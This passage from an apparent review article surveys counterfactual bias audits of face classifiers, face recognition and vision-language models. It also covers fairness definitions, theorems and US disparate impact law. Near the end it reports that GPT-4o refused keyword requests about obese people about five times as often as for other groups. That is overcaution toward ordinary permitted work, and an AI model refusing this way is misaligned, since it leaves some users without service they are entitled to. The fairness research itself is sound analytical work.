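The IBM team also trained new classifiers on faces cropped to remove all hair, and the gap persisted. With one set of facial features, accuracy was 66% for dark-skinned women and 81% for light-skinned women. A gap can therefore arise without hair, but an ordinary classifier may still use hair, since cropping forced the new classifiers to rely on other features. The team also searched for the smallest part of a face that was enough for a classifier to answer "female", and found mainly lips, eyes and cheeks, often with makeup. Both studies therefore suggest that makeup matters and find little effect of skin tone, but they differ on how much hair matters.

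### Objections to the transects result

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested research classifiers rather than commercial products. They defend this choice by saying that companies can change their systems at any time, whereas anyone can retrain a research classifier and repeat the experiment. They also say their classifiers made the same pattern of errors on the parliamentary portraits as the commercial classifiers did. But two systems can fail on the same people for different reasons, so the shared pattern is weak evidence that hair also explains the errors of Microsoft's or IBM's product.

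*Characterizing Bias in Classifiers using Generative Models* (McDuff, Ma and colleagues, 2019), a Microsoft study, tested commercial systems from IBM and SightEngine on generated faces. The researchers trained a generator to produce small portraits of men and women from four broad groups. IBM's software failed to find a face in 16.9% of the pictures of Black people, about four times its rate for Northeast Asian people. But its gender classification was worst on Northeast Asian faces, with 20% errors compared with 9% on Black faces. Both products misclassified men more often than women. McDuff and colleagues suggest that fringes and makeup on some of the men may have contributed. They did not match the faces across groups, so they could not separate the effects of such features from those of race.

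The transects study has four authors, all of whom list Amazon Web Services as an affiliation, two of them alongside a university. Amazon sold a face classifier that had done badly on darker-skinned women in the 2018 retest, so it stood to gain from a finding that skin tone was not to blame. IBM had a similar interest in the recolouring study. These interests make independent checks more valuable, though they are no reason to dismiss either result. As far as Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues (2026) could tell in *Counterface*, the team never released the transect images, which makes such checks harder.

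The generator's unrequested changes are a more direct problem. The regression could adjust for the extra beards because the raters had judged facial hair, but they had not rated earrings. After collecting the ratings, the authors noticed that the generator tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman. A classifier could use an earring as evidence that the face is a woman's and so make fewer mistakes on dark-skinned women in particular. This could hide the effect that the study failed to find.

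The authors reply that once someone spots such a change, raters can label it, the regression can adjust for it, and the team can correct the direction of the edit. This is an advantage over collected photographs, but the authors published the result without making the correction.

The experiment did not control for other features. Nobody rated the shape of the lips, eyes or cheeks, which the IBM team suspected of causing the gap. The authors recommend a longer list of attributes for industrial use, and they concede that no tool can yet identify the faces a generator cannot produce. StyleGAN2 also tends to produce white-looking faces unless the user steers it toward others. The authors' claim that the measured effects are a property of the algorithm, valid for any population, is therefore too strong.

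### Opposite effects on women and men

A later experiment suggests another reason why the study may have missed an effect. Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, took 30,000 celebrity photographs and had a generator reconstruct each one, then made versions with lighter and darker skin. They tested three commercial gender classifiers and a public one trained on FairFace. These are the error rates that follow from their accuracy figures:

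| System | Women, darker | Women, unchanged | Women, lighter | Men, darker | Men, unchanged | Men, lighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 2.3% | 5.2% | 9.3% |
| Microsoft | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 4.2% | 7.4% |
| Clarifai | 7.0% | 4.7% | 4.0% | 7.8% | 14.1% | 19.9% |
| FairFace | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 3.4% | 7.1% | 12.4% |

All four systems were more likely to answer "female" when the skin was lighter. Darker skin therefore led to more errors on women and fewer on men. The transects regression used a single skin-colour coefficient for both genders, so these opposite effects would partly cancel. Balakrishnan and colleagues also compared women and men separately, which would have revealed a large effect. But they averaged only about 670 faces for each combination of gender, hair length and skin tone, too few to detect a change of one or two points.

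Thong and colleagues compared each edited face with its reconstruction rather than the original photograph, because reconstruction sometimes altered the background or gaze direction. They report no human ratings of the edited faces. Lighter skin may go along with makeup or softer features in the generator's training images, which would make the lighter versions look more feminine too. Recolouring real photographs is less prone to this problem, since changing the brightness cannot reshape a face, and it also corrected a few errors on dark-skinned women. Together, the experiments suggest that skin tone affects gender classifiers by a few percentage points at most, far less than the gaps of 20 to 35 points in *Gender Shades*.

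Skin also varies in hue, from red to yellow, which the usual light-to-dark scales don't measure. Hue hardly affected gender classification, but when Thong and colleagues made the skin redder, the accuracy of Microsoft's smile detector on people who were not smiling fell from 80.8% to 69.8%. An audit that varied only lightness would have missed most of this drop.

### Face recognition without real identities

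A gender classifier can be tested on generated faces if people judge the gender of each one. Testing face verification requires knowing whether two images show the same person, but generated faces have no real identity to check against. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, used human judgements of identity instead.

They began with 100 faces, chosen for realism and variety from 1,000 random ones, and made six versions of each, so that every face appeared as a man and as a woman who looked Black, East Asian and white. Each of the 600 faces stood for one invented person. They then made 16 further images of each person by changing the angle of the head, the lighting, the age or the expression, which brought the total to 10,200 images. Because they applied the same angles and lighting to everyone, a gap between groups could not result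 from one group's photographs being badly lit, which can happen with collected data.

They used these images to form 12,000 pairs meant to show the same person and 36,000 meant to show different people of the same race and gender. Nine raters looked at each pair and chose one of five answers, from "likely same" to "likely different". The team turned the answers into numbers from 0 for the same person to 1 for different people, dropped the two highest and two lowest, and averaged the other five. The team counted a pair as one person if the average was 0.3 or less, even if the pair was meant to show different people. They collected 555,000 judgements in total, including ratings of single faces.

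In such a test, a false non-match means that the system rejects a pair that the raters judged to be the same person, so the error rates measure disagreement with the raters. These rates would be misleading if the raters judged some groups less accurately. People are usually better at telling apart faces of their own race, and the team did not control where the raters came from. If many raters found two different Black faces hard to distinguish, they could label the pair as one person, and a system that correctly separated the faces would be counted as making a false non-match. Liang and colleagues saw no clear differences between groups in the spread of the ratings, and the results looked similar with a cut-off of 0.2 or 0.4. This suggests that the choice of cut-off had little effect, but it can't exclude a bias that the raters share. The researchers suggest repeating the test with photographs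 of real people, whose identity is known.

Raters could also have relied on hairstyle, which stays nearly the same across the images of one invented person. The team removed the hair and found similar trends.

The three public research models tested were less accurate on Black and East Asian faces than on white ones. The size of the gap and the group most affected depended on what changed between the two images. When the head turned, one model did much worse on Black women than on any other group. When age changed, all three did worst on Black men. Lighting produced smaller differences between groups, and there was no consistent gap between women and men. The models also gave higher similarity scores to two different people of the same race and gender than to people from different groups, which is why NIST compares faces within the same group.

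The racial gap broadly agrees with NIST's results on real photographs, but the experiment does not prove that race alone caused it. Liang and colleagues found the directions for race and gender by labelling 100,000 faces with an existing classifier, a shortcut that the transects study had avoided. If the generator drew Black faces with less variety, different people in that group would also look more alike to both the models and the raters.

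### Automating the checks

The cost of human raters limits how many attributes a team can check. Ramesh and colleagues replaced most of the raters with software, and they estimate that the automated checks cost about $650. Their dataset, CounterFace, contains 11,821 pairs of images that cover 20 attributes, from a smile to a face mask, in eight groups (women and men who look Black, East Asian, Indian or white).

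The researchers first generated portraits with a diffusion model, which produces images from written descriptions. Descriptions such as "an Indian man" gave faces that were too similar, so they used the names of 150 celebrities for each group. They then added or removed one attribute at a time, which gave 144,000 candidate pairs. They kept a pair only if it had no visible distortions, the requested change was present, and no other attribute on the list had changed, apart from closely related ones. Commercial vision-language models checked the attributes.

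Unwanted changes were common. Of 26,733 pairs that passed the first two filters, fewer than half passed the third.

To check the software, the team surveyed 900 people about a sample of accepted and rejected pairs. For 95% of the pairs, most respondents saw the same person in both images. Agreement on the attributes was lower. At least one respondent agreed with the software on 84% of the accepted pairs, the figure the authors emphasise, but a majority agreed on only 63%, which leaves more than a third of the accepted pairs doubtful by the stricter standard.

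They tested six face recognition systems, including those from Amazon and Face++. Both images in every pair are supposed to show the same person, so the test can measure false non-matches but not false matches, where NIST finds the largest differences between groups. They set each system's threshold to accept 0.1% of pairs of different people.

Amazon's system made no errors in any group when only skin tone changed. The other systems made few such errors, though Face++ rejected 12.5% of white men whose skin the editor had darkened. With about 75 pairs per group, finding no errors is compatible with a true error rate of up to 4%. The skin-tone checks were also unreliable for East Asian women, for whom the software's results matched people's judgments less than half the time.

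Covering part of the face had a much larger effect. When the editor added sunglasses, Amazon's system failed to match 24% of East Asian men and 29% of East Asian women, but no more than 4% of any other group. A thick beard caused errors on 24% of East Asian men, 28% of Black women and 56% of East Asian women. The figures for women matter little in ordinary use, but the error rate for East Asian men could affect someone who grows a beard after his passport photograph is taken. The authors suspect that the training data contained few bearded East Asian men.

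These pairs support causal claims about the beard or the sunglasses, but not about race. Each pair shows the same person with one accessory or feature changed, whereas comparing groups means comparing different invented people, whose sunglasses may also differ in size or darkness. The six matched versions of each face in Liang and colleagues are better suited to studying race.

Ramesh and colleagues also measured the third filter's effect. Without it, the error rate of Amazon's system on Black women with an added thick beard rose from 28% to 92%. An auditor who skipped the filter would have blamed the beard for all of these errors. Some of the difference may come from how heavy the beards were. The software recorded only whether a beard was present, so the pairs that passed the filter may have had lighter beards.

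Finally, they ran one of their systems, ArcFace, on the images that Liang and colleagues had released. Smiling is the only change that both datasets include. On the older images, ArcFace failed on 50% of the pairs in which a Black woman's smile differed, the worst result of any group. On CounterFace, Black women had much lower error rates for smiling than other groups. The authors suggest that the older set's looser control of other attributes may explain the difference, but say they cannot isolate the cause. Another possible reason is the threshold, which they had set on their own generated faces. On the older images, ArcFace rejected up to 95% of the pairs in which the head had turned, which suggests that the threshold did not suit those images.

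## Why a paired test and a group comparison can disagree

The classifiers that Balakrishnan and colleagues trained made the most errors on dark-skinned women in the parliamentary portraits, yet skin tone had little effect on their errors on generated faces. One of the tests may be flawed, but two sound tests can also disagree, because they check for different kinds of fairness and a classifier can satisfy one without the other.

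### Two definitions of fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, supply the definition behind paired tests. A prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. In symbols, a predictor is counterfactually fair if, for everyone with protected attribute a and other features x, for every answer y and every alternative a′,

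P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Ŷ is the prediction, and U stands for unobserved background factors, such as temperament. A←a′ means setting the attribute A to a′ and letting the variables it affects change accordingly.

In an example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. Members of one racial group also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If a member of this group had been of another race, he might have bought a blue car and paid less, so the price is unfair even though the insurer never asked about race. A predictor may still use anything that the protected attribute does not cause.

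Group comparisons need a different standard. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, propose equalized odds: among people with the same correct answer Y, every group should get each prediction equally often. For yes-or-no questions this means

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

An older standard, demographic parity, requires a model to answer "yes" equally often for each group, whatever the correct answers are. Hardt and colleagues object that this can rule out a perfect predictor. If the women in a set of photographs smile more often than the men, a smile detector that makes no mistakes violates demographic parity but satisfies equalized odds.

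An auditor can measure how far a classifier departs from each standard:

flip rate = (number of pairs on which the prediction changes) ÷ (number of pairs)

group gap = the largest value, over all y and y′, of | P(Ŷ = y′ | A = 0, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = y′ | A = 1, Y = y) |

This version of the group gap compares smiling women with smiling men and unsmiling women with unsmiling men, and reports the larger difference.

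Hardt and colleagues also prove that different causal structures can produce exactly the same predictions, correct answers and group labels, so no test that uses only these three, including their own, can always identify which structure produced them. A group comparison therefore cannot replace a paired test, however many photographs it includes.

### A classifier that follows hair length

A paired test cannot replace a group comparison either. Suppose a smile detector outputs "yes" for anyone with long hair and "no" for everyone else. An auditor runs it on 100 women and 100 men, all of them smiling, so the correct answer is always "yes". 80 of the women and 10 of the men have long hair. The detector therefore outputs "yes" for 80% of the women and 10% of the men, a group gap of 70 percentage points.

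She then edits every photograph to make each woman look like a man and each man look like a woman. The edit changes the jaw, the brow and any beard but leaves the hair unchanged. No prediction changes, so the flip rate is zero.

The result depends on her decision about the hair. If she thinks that people wear their hair long partly because they are women, hair length is a consequence of the attribute and should change with it. As women, 80% of these people would have long hair, and as men 10%, so between 70% and 90% of the predictions would flip. The exact figure depends on whether the people with long hair as men would also have it as women, and no dataset can settle that, because nobody appears in it as both. (Some philosophers object to the whole idea of changing a person's race or gender in thought.)

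The opposite can also happen, with predictions changing in the paired test but no gap in the group comparison. Suppose another detector outputs "yes" for 50 of 100 smiling women. When the auditor edits their images to look like men, 10 predictions change from "yes" to "no" and 10 from "no" to "yes". The flip rate is 20%, but the detector still outputs "yes" for 50 images. If the real men in her sample resemble the edited women in every way that affects the detector, it outputs "yes" for half of them too, and the group gap is zero.

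*Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma, 2020) uses a measure that would not class this second detector as biased. It treats flips as bias only if they go one way more often than the other. This is a sensible way to screen out a classifier that changes its answer after any edit. But it also misses unfairness to individuals, since a woman who lost a "yes" because of her face is not helped when another woman gains one.

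An auditor who uses such a measure also has to keep track of the direction of each edit. If she edits women into men and men into women, a detector that always favours the female version will produce "yes" to "no" flips in the first set and "no" to "yes" flips in the second. If she pooled the two sets, the flips would seem to cancel.

### Both measures on the same models

*Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2024) measured flip rates and group gaps on the same classifiers. The study started from two public collections of real photographs, CelebA and Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). The task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA and smiles in LFW.

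To make the pairs, the team used InstructPix2Pix, an image-editing model that follows written instructions, to turn the woman in a test photograph into a man or the man into a woman. Five annotators then judged each pair against a list of visible features such as the jawline, brow ridge and facial hair. The team let makeup change as well, because the model tended to remove it from women's faces. The team kept a pair only if at least three annotators accepted it, which reduced the CelebA pairs from 720 to 230 and the LFW pairs from 632 to 144. The resulting sets are called CelebA-CF and LFW-CF.

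Jung and colleagues compared ordinary training with training for consistency, which penalises a classifier for representing the two images in a pair differently. They trained each version four times and averaged the results. The figures after "±" are standard deviations across the four runs:

| Test set | Training | Accuracy | Flip rate | Group gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Ordinary | 95.53% | 10.26% | 47.10 ± 5.57 |
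| CelebA | Consistency | 94.10% | 2.53% | 51.01 ± 1.71 |
| LFW | Ordinary | 90.85% | 18.06% | 7.66 ± 0.49 |
| LFW | Consistency | 89.77% | 9.20% | 8.74 ± 1.43 |

The increases in the group gap after consistency training are too small, given how much the results varied between runs, to show that the training made the gap worse, as the paper claims. In the table, the flip rate fell by three-quarters on CelebA and by half on LFW, with no sign of a smaller group gap.

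The CelebA gap is very large for a classifier that is right 95% of the time. The classifier probably missed many of the blond men, which had little effect on its accuracy because most blond people in the collection are women.

One weakness of the comparison is that the team computed the group gap on the full original test sets but the flip rate only on the pairs that annotators kept. On CelebA, the annotators rejected 80% of the edits that started from a man but only 57% of those that started from a woman, so about two-thirds of the remaining pairs began as pictures of women. This difference in test data may account for some of the disagreement, but it can hardly explain why one measure fell so far while the other did not.

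### How large a gap can remain

Jung and colleagues explain the result with a theorem about a third attribute, G, that is correlated with the protected attribute but not caused by it. Their main example is hair length. They define sex by what is visible in the face, and facial features such as a beard or a heavy brow do not cause short hair.

Let x_Y be the part of the picture that shows the correct answer, such as the mouth, and x_G the part that shows G, such as the length of the hair. For any counterfactually fair classifier,

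| P(Ŷ = y′ | A = 0, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = y′ | A = 1, Y = y) | ≤ Σ P(x_Y | Y = y) × D(x_Y)

where the sum runs over all x_Y and

D(x_Y) = the largest value, over x_G and x_G′, of | P(Ŷ = y′ | x_Y, x_G) − P(Ŷ = y′ | x_Y, x_G′) |

D is the most that a prediction can change when only the third attribute changes. The group gap of a counterfactually fair classifier cannot exceed its average sensitivity to the third attribute.

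The proof has three steps. First, because the classifier is counterfactually fair, the visible features of sex don't affect its predictions once x_Y and x_G are fixed. Second, x_Y is assumed to have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same correct answer, so only differences in x_G can produce a gap. Third, an average of differences in prediction cannot be larger than the largest of them.

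For the smile detector that follows hair length, D is 1, so the theorem allows a gap of up to 100 points. The actual gap is 70 points because the detector's sensitivity to hair (100 points) is multiplied by the difference between the groups in how common long hair is (80% minus 10%). The theorem doesn't include this second factor, so it shows only that a large gap is possible even when the detector is perfectly consistent on pairs.

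The assumption about x_Y may also fail. If the blond men in CelebA tend to have darker blond hair than the blond women, a classifier could miss more of the men without using any third attribute.

To test the explanation, the team changed the hair length in 160 CelebA photographs. They painted strokes by hand where hair should be added or removed, and a generator filled in the rest. The ordinary classifier changed its answer on 15.3% of the images and the consistency-trained one on 20.4%. The team suggests that a classifier that can no longer use one shortcut relies more on another. The result is consistent with this, but the difference is about eight photographs. Hair length is also an awkward choice when the task is to recognise hair colour, because lengthening blond hair puts more blond hair in the picture.

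An artificial experiment gives clearer support. The team used small pictures of animals and vehicles, with graininess as the protected attribute and altered contrast as the third attribute, and controlled how often the two occurred together. Consistency training kept the flip rate low throughout, but the group gap grew as graininess and contrast became more correlated.

### A remedy

The theorem suggests that developers can reduce the gap by making a consistent classifier less sensitive to the third attribute. Jung and colleagues do this with counterfactual knowledge distillation. They train an ordinary classifier as a "teacher" because it seemed to rely less on hair length than the consistency-trained one. They average the teacher's internal representations of the two images in each pair, then train a new classifier to reproduce that average for both images. This discourages the new classifier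 from treating the two images differently, while copying the teacher keeps it from relying more heavily on hair length.

On CelebA, the method reduced the group gap from 47.1 to 13.2 points and the flip rate from 10.3% to 4.4%, while accuracy fell by 2.5 points. On LFW, it reduced the gap from 7.7 to 1.9 points and the flip rate from 18.1% to 7.9%, while accuracy fell by 1.6 points. When the team instead used a consistency-trained classifier as the teacher, the gaps were much larger, at 34.5 points on CelebA and 9.3 on LFW, which supports their explanation of why the method works.

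It had the smallest group gap of all the methods tested on both sets, but the lead over the closest rivals was smaller than the variation between runs. One of those rivals aims directly at group differences and uses no pairs unless someone adds them. By itself it reduced the LFW gap to 2.2 points but left the flip rate at 16.1%, so fixing the group gap doesn't automatically fix the flips either. (The authors say that methods of this kind barely affect flips. That is true on LFW, but on CelebA three of the five they tested cut the flip rate by between 39% and 55%.)

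The choice of photographs can also reverse a ranking. On the edited CelebA images alone, the ordinary classifier had a group gap of 15.9 points and the new method had one of 21.9. These figures are rough because they come from only 230 images divided by sex and hair colour, but an auditor with only the edited images would have concluded that the new method widened the gap.

### Why data in tables seemed to give another answer

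Earlier researchers found that counterfactual fairness implies group fairness. They worked mostly with tables of data, such as school grades or incomes, and their results depend on conditions that are easy to overlook.

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, prove that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity if the background factors it uses are independent of the protected attribute. This condition mattered in their experiment on law student data. A method whose estimated background factors were unrelated to race and gender made similar predictions for every group. Another method that also counted as counterfactually fair used factors that differed between groups, and its predictions differed too.

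Silva, who co-proposed counterfactual fairness, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). He agrees that the implication holds in this special case but says it fails when a predictor uses features that come before the protected attribute and are related to it. He also rejects Rosenblatt and Witter's claim that demographic parity leads back to counterfactual fairness. Two causal models can fit the same data equally well but give different predictions of what would have happened to a particular person, so equal rates across groups cannot show that each person was treated fairly.

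The result closest to Jung and colleagues' question comes from Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*. They show that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to equalized odds if the features that the attribute doesn't affect are related to it only through the correct answer. They require three further conditions:

- Nothing in the model causes both the protected attribute and the other variables.
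- The attribute and the correct answer are associated without either causing the other, for instance because of how people entered the dataset.
- Causal effects do not happen to cancel exactly.

The detector that responds to hair length violates the main condition, because hair length correlates with sex even among smiling people. The detector whose flips cancel violates the last condition. Exact cancellation should be rare, but near-cancellation is enough to make a group gap too small to notice.

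Anthis and Veitch tested their result on income data with a simulated protected attribute. When the attribute and the correct answer both influenced who entered the dataset, the counterfactually fair predictor came within 0.2 percentage points of equalized odds but missed demographic parity by 13 points. When the attribute instead distorted the recorded answers, the predictor met demographic parity almost exactly but missed equalized odds by 9 points. The simulation confirms the mathematics, but it cannot show how often these conditions occur in real data, because the researchers built them into the dataset.

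Jung and colleagues argue that images differ from tables because sex in a table usually means a fact fixed at birth, which comes before everything else in the record. In a photograph, it means a set of visible features, and hair length can accompany those features without being caused by them. This explains their result well, but independence can fail in tables too. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, point out that under independence, the men who applied to law school would all still have applied if they had been born female, and their grades would look like those of the women who actually applied. In the 1950s, many of these men would probably not have gone to college had they been born female.

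The same problem can arise in any dataset that includes only some people, as almost all datasets do. The women and men in CelebA, for example, may have become famous for different reasons and at different ages. An auditor therefore can't infer a small group gap from a low flip rate just because a theorem connects the two under other conditions.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The flip rate measures how often a person's result would have been different if they had looked like a member of another group. The group gap measures how much worse the results are for people in one group, as they actually are, than for people in another with the same correct answer. US discrimination law makes a similar distinction. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately harms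 one group, whether or not anyone intended it.

Paired tests are closer to disparate treatment. Anthis and Veitch note that judges often reason in counterfactuals, as in the "but-for causation" test in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020). In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a death-penalty case, the Supreme Court held that a racial disparity was not enough without evidence that race had played a part. But a flip doesn't prove that anyone intended to discriminate, and an employer could intentionally discriminate by using hair length as a stand-in for sex and still have a flip rate of zero.

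Group comparisons are closer to disparate impact, though lawyers usually compare selection rates instead of error rates. Under the "80% rule" that Hardt and colleagues mention, a practice is suspect if one group's selection rate is no more than 80% of another's. If everyone who got a "yes" from the detector that follows hair length were given a job interview, men's selection rate would be 12.5% of women's.

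Showing a disparity is also only the first step in such a case. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes the traditional test in employment law. Workers must show that a specific policy caused a significant disparity. The employer can reply that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose, but the workers can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. A retrained classifier with a much smaller gap and nearly the same accuracy, like the one Jung and colleagues built, might be such an alternative.

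The federal government is now trying to narrow this kind of liability. In June 2026, Knappenberger reports, the Justice Department concluded that the employment guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they disregard an employer's likely intent. The Education Department dropped its own rule the next month, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law, has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Law360's *Employment Authority* describes a disparate impact case that is headed to the Supreme Court.

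In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, opposes the change. She argues that existing civil rights law is one of the few ways to hold employers accountable for automated hiring, and that any screening tool should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. A tool that selects for long hair would fail that test even if its flip rate were zero.

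If the government's view prevails, a gap between groups will count for less on its own and evidence about causes will count for more, because the Justice Department wants workers to prove that the challenged practice itself caused the disparity. The usual paired test would not always provide that evidence. With the detector that responds to hair length, editing the applicants' apparent sex would show no effect, while editing their hair length would reveal the cause.

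## Vision-language models tested on generated and edited images of people

The smile detector's output changes with hair length, which is a feature of the person. A vision-language model usually processes a whole scene, so its output can also depend on other things in the picture, such as a kitchen or a skateboard. If women appear in kitchens more often than men do, comparing the model's outputs for the two groups cannot separate its response to women from its response to kitchens. Researchers have tried to separate these effects by generating matched scenes and by editing the people in real photographs.

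### Searching real photographs

Auditors often test CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, as a search engine. The auditor enters a query that doesn't mention gender, CLIP ranks a collection of photographs by how well they match it, and she counts the men and women near the top. The usual score is MaxSkew. For a group A and the top K results,

Skew_A@K = ln(share of A in the top K ÷ share of A in the whole collection)

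MaxSkew@K is the largest of these values over all groups, averaged over many queries. If half the people in the collection are men and 16 of the top 25 results show men, the skew towards men is ln(0.64 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.25. A score of 0 means the top results have the same mix as the collection. A random ranking scores above 0, because random picks rarely match the collection's mix exactly and the measure uses the most over-represented group.

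In *Balancing the Picture*, Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023) examined how this score behaves on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with five human-written captions each. They labelled a photograph as showing a man if its captions contained masculine words and no feminine ones, and the reverse for women. This gave them a test set of 1,275 photographs of men and 539 of women. For queries, they made the captions gender-neutral, so a man sleeping with his cat became a person sleeping with their cat.

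They then compared CLIP with a simple word-matching system. It ranks captions by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. All the captions were neutral, so it had no access to gender. These are the MaxSkew scores:

| System | Top 25 | Top 100 | Top 25, equal numbers of men and women | Top 100, equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
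| Word matching | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| CLIP | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The word-matching system scored about as biased as CLIP because context and gender are correlated in COCO. Men are over-represented in sports scenes, and women in kitchens, bathrooms, streets and parks, so a query about skateboarding returns mostly men even if the system ignores gender. Using equal numbers of men and women overall doesn't solve this, since most of the skateboarders are still men.

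The comparison shows that a system can score 0.28 on these photographs without any gender bias, so the score alone is not evidence of bias. It does not prove that CLIP ignores gender. The word-matching system ranks captions and CLIP ranks photographs, so similar scores can have different causes. Neutral captions also reveal more about gender than backgrounds do. Given one picture of a man and one of a woman, a classifier using only the neutral captions correctly identified which was which 78% of the time. A classifier using the photographs with the people blacked out did so 63% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

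An older measure, Bias@K, is worse. It divides the difference between the numbers of men and women in the top results by their total. On COCO's top five, a random ranking scored 0.37, higher than CLIP's 0.20, because the collection contains more than twice as many men as women.

### Generated scenes

Researchers can break the link between scene and gender by generating every scene with every kind of person in it. Howard, Madasu and colleagues at Intel did this on a very large scale in *SocialCounterfactuals* (2023). They wrote captions for 260 occupations, such as "A photo of an Asian female doctor", combining two attributes at a time from race (six groups), gender (two) and physical characteristics (skinny, obese, young, old or tattooed). Stable Diffusion then turned the captions into images.

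Changing two words in a caption normally changes the whole picture. To prevent this, the team used cross-attention control. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, and at each step it computes maps of which words affect which parts of the image. If the images in a set share these maps, the building site and the pose stay roughly the same while the person changes. Sharing the maps for too many steps blocks necessary changes to the person, but if they are shared for too few, the background changes too. The best number of steps varies, so the team made 100 candidates for every caption and randomly varied the proportion of steps with shared maps between 10% and 90%.

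This produced 5.4 million images. The team kept a set only if CLIP scored each image as similar enough to its caption and to the other images in the set, which removed 93% of the sets. Further filters removed indecent pictures and sets in which CLIP could not detect the intended attributes. The final dataset has 170,832 images in 13,824 sets. In a sample checked by hand, the last filter raised the share of images that matched their captions from 90.8% to 97.5%.

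Howard and colleagues searched the images of each occupation with a neutral query, such as "a construction worker", and computed MaxSkew. For race and gender, which form 12 groups, they used the top 12 results. On a test set of occupations, MaxSkew averaged 1.02 for CLIP, 0.98 for FLAVA and 1.40 for ALIP. They report significant skew in all six models they tested, which date from 2021 to 2023.

That is misleading for CLIP and FLAVA, because 12 random picks would score about 1.0 on average. When one group takes three of the 12 places instead of one, the score is ln 3, or 1.1. A model that ignored race and gender completely would rank the 12 versions of a scene together and score close to 0. CLIP therefore does react to differences between the versions, but its average score doesn't show that it favours any group. ALIP's score is well above chance.

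The number of groups also undermines a comparison with real photographs. The team concludes that its own dataset reveals much more skew than two real collections, on which CLIP scored only 0.27 and 0.32. But the real collections were scored on far fewer groups, which lowers both the score expected by chance and the highest possible score. Further training on the generated images reduced CLIP's scores on the two real collections to 0.22 and 0.28, which is a better sign that the generated images are relevant to real ones. The extra training also lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, from 59% to 55%.

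The choice of generated images can change which group appears worst off. *Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples* (Howard, Madasu and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version of the dataset, for which the team selected images by a different rule. The model SLIP had its smallest gender skew for Middle Eastern people in that version and its largest for them in the later one. A search for doctors returned mainly white men in the earlier version but favoured Indian men in the later one. The image generator also changed details other than race. It drew white, Black and Latino football players as American footballers, and Indian, Asian and Middle Eastern ones as soccer players.

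### Asking models to describe generated people

Unlike CLIP, which only ranks images, newer models write about them. In *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024) gave the SocialCounterfactuals images to five open models from 2023 and 2024, and some of the images to OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024). They collected over 57 million responses to requests such as "What are 5 keywords that describe the characteristics of this person?" An automatic tool scored each response for toxicity from 0 to 1. For every set of matched images, the team subtracted the lowest score from the highest.

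With the keyword request, this gap averaged 0.10 to 0.20 for the open models in the race and gender sets, and 0.05 for GPT-4o. Like MaxSkew, the gap would be above zero even if no group were treated differently, because responses vary and one of the 12 has to score highest. Each group's share of the most toxic responses is more informative. Black men and women make up two of the 12 groups, or 17%, but 40% to 50% of the most toxic responses in the high-gap sets were about them. In the sets that vary gender and physique, obese people make up 20% of the images, but 60% to 80% of the most toxic responses were about them. Some of this may reflect accurate but unkind keywords such as "fat", which could raise the score.

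GPT-4o's low toxicity scores are partly due to refusals, which can't be toxic. It declined 4% to 6% of the keyword requests about obese people, about five times its rate for other groups. These refusals improve its scores but make it less useful for pictures of obese people.

*Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2024) introduced PAIRS, a much smaller set of the same kind. The researchers used the image generator Midjourney to make four versions of each of 50 ambiguous scenes, showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman. They checked all 200 images by eye and tested four open models from 2023.

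When a picture fit two jobs, all four models chose the male-dominated one more often for men than for women. They tended to call a man in hospital scrubs a doctor and a woman in scrubs a nurse. Three of the four rated white people higher in social status than Black people, though the difference was statistically significant for only two. The researchers also tested ten scenes that could suggest a crime. For a picture of a person opening a window, for example, they asked whether the person was a burglar or the homeowner. Across the ten scenes, the models gave similar answers for Black and white people.

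When they asked for stories and descriptions of the same ten scenes, they found clear bias against Black men or women in three of them. All four models associated a Black man in an orange prison jumpsuit with crime, and none associated the white woman with it. One model wrote that the white woman felt confident in her orange suit. There were exceptions, such as a model that treated only the white man in a ski mask as a criminal. With so few scenes, the results are better evidence that an either-or question can miss a bias than of how common the bias is.

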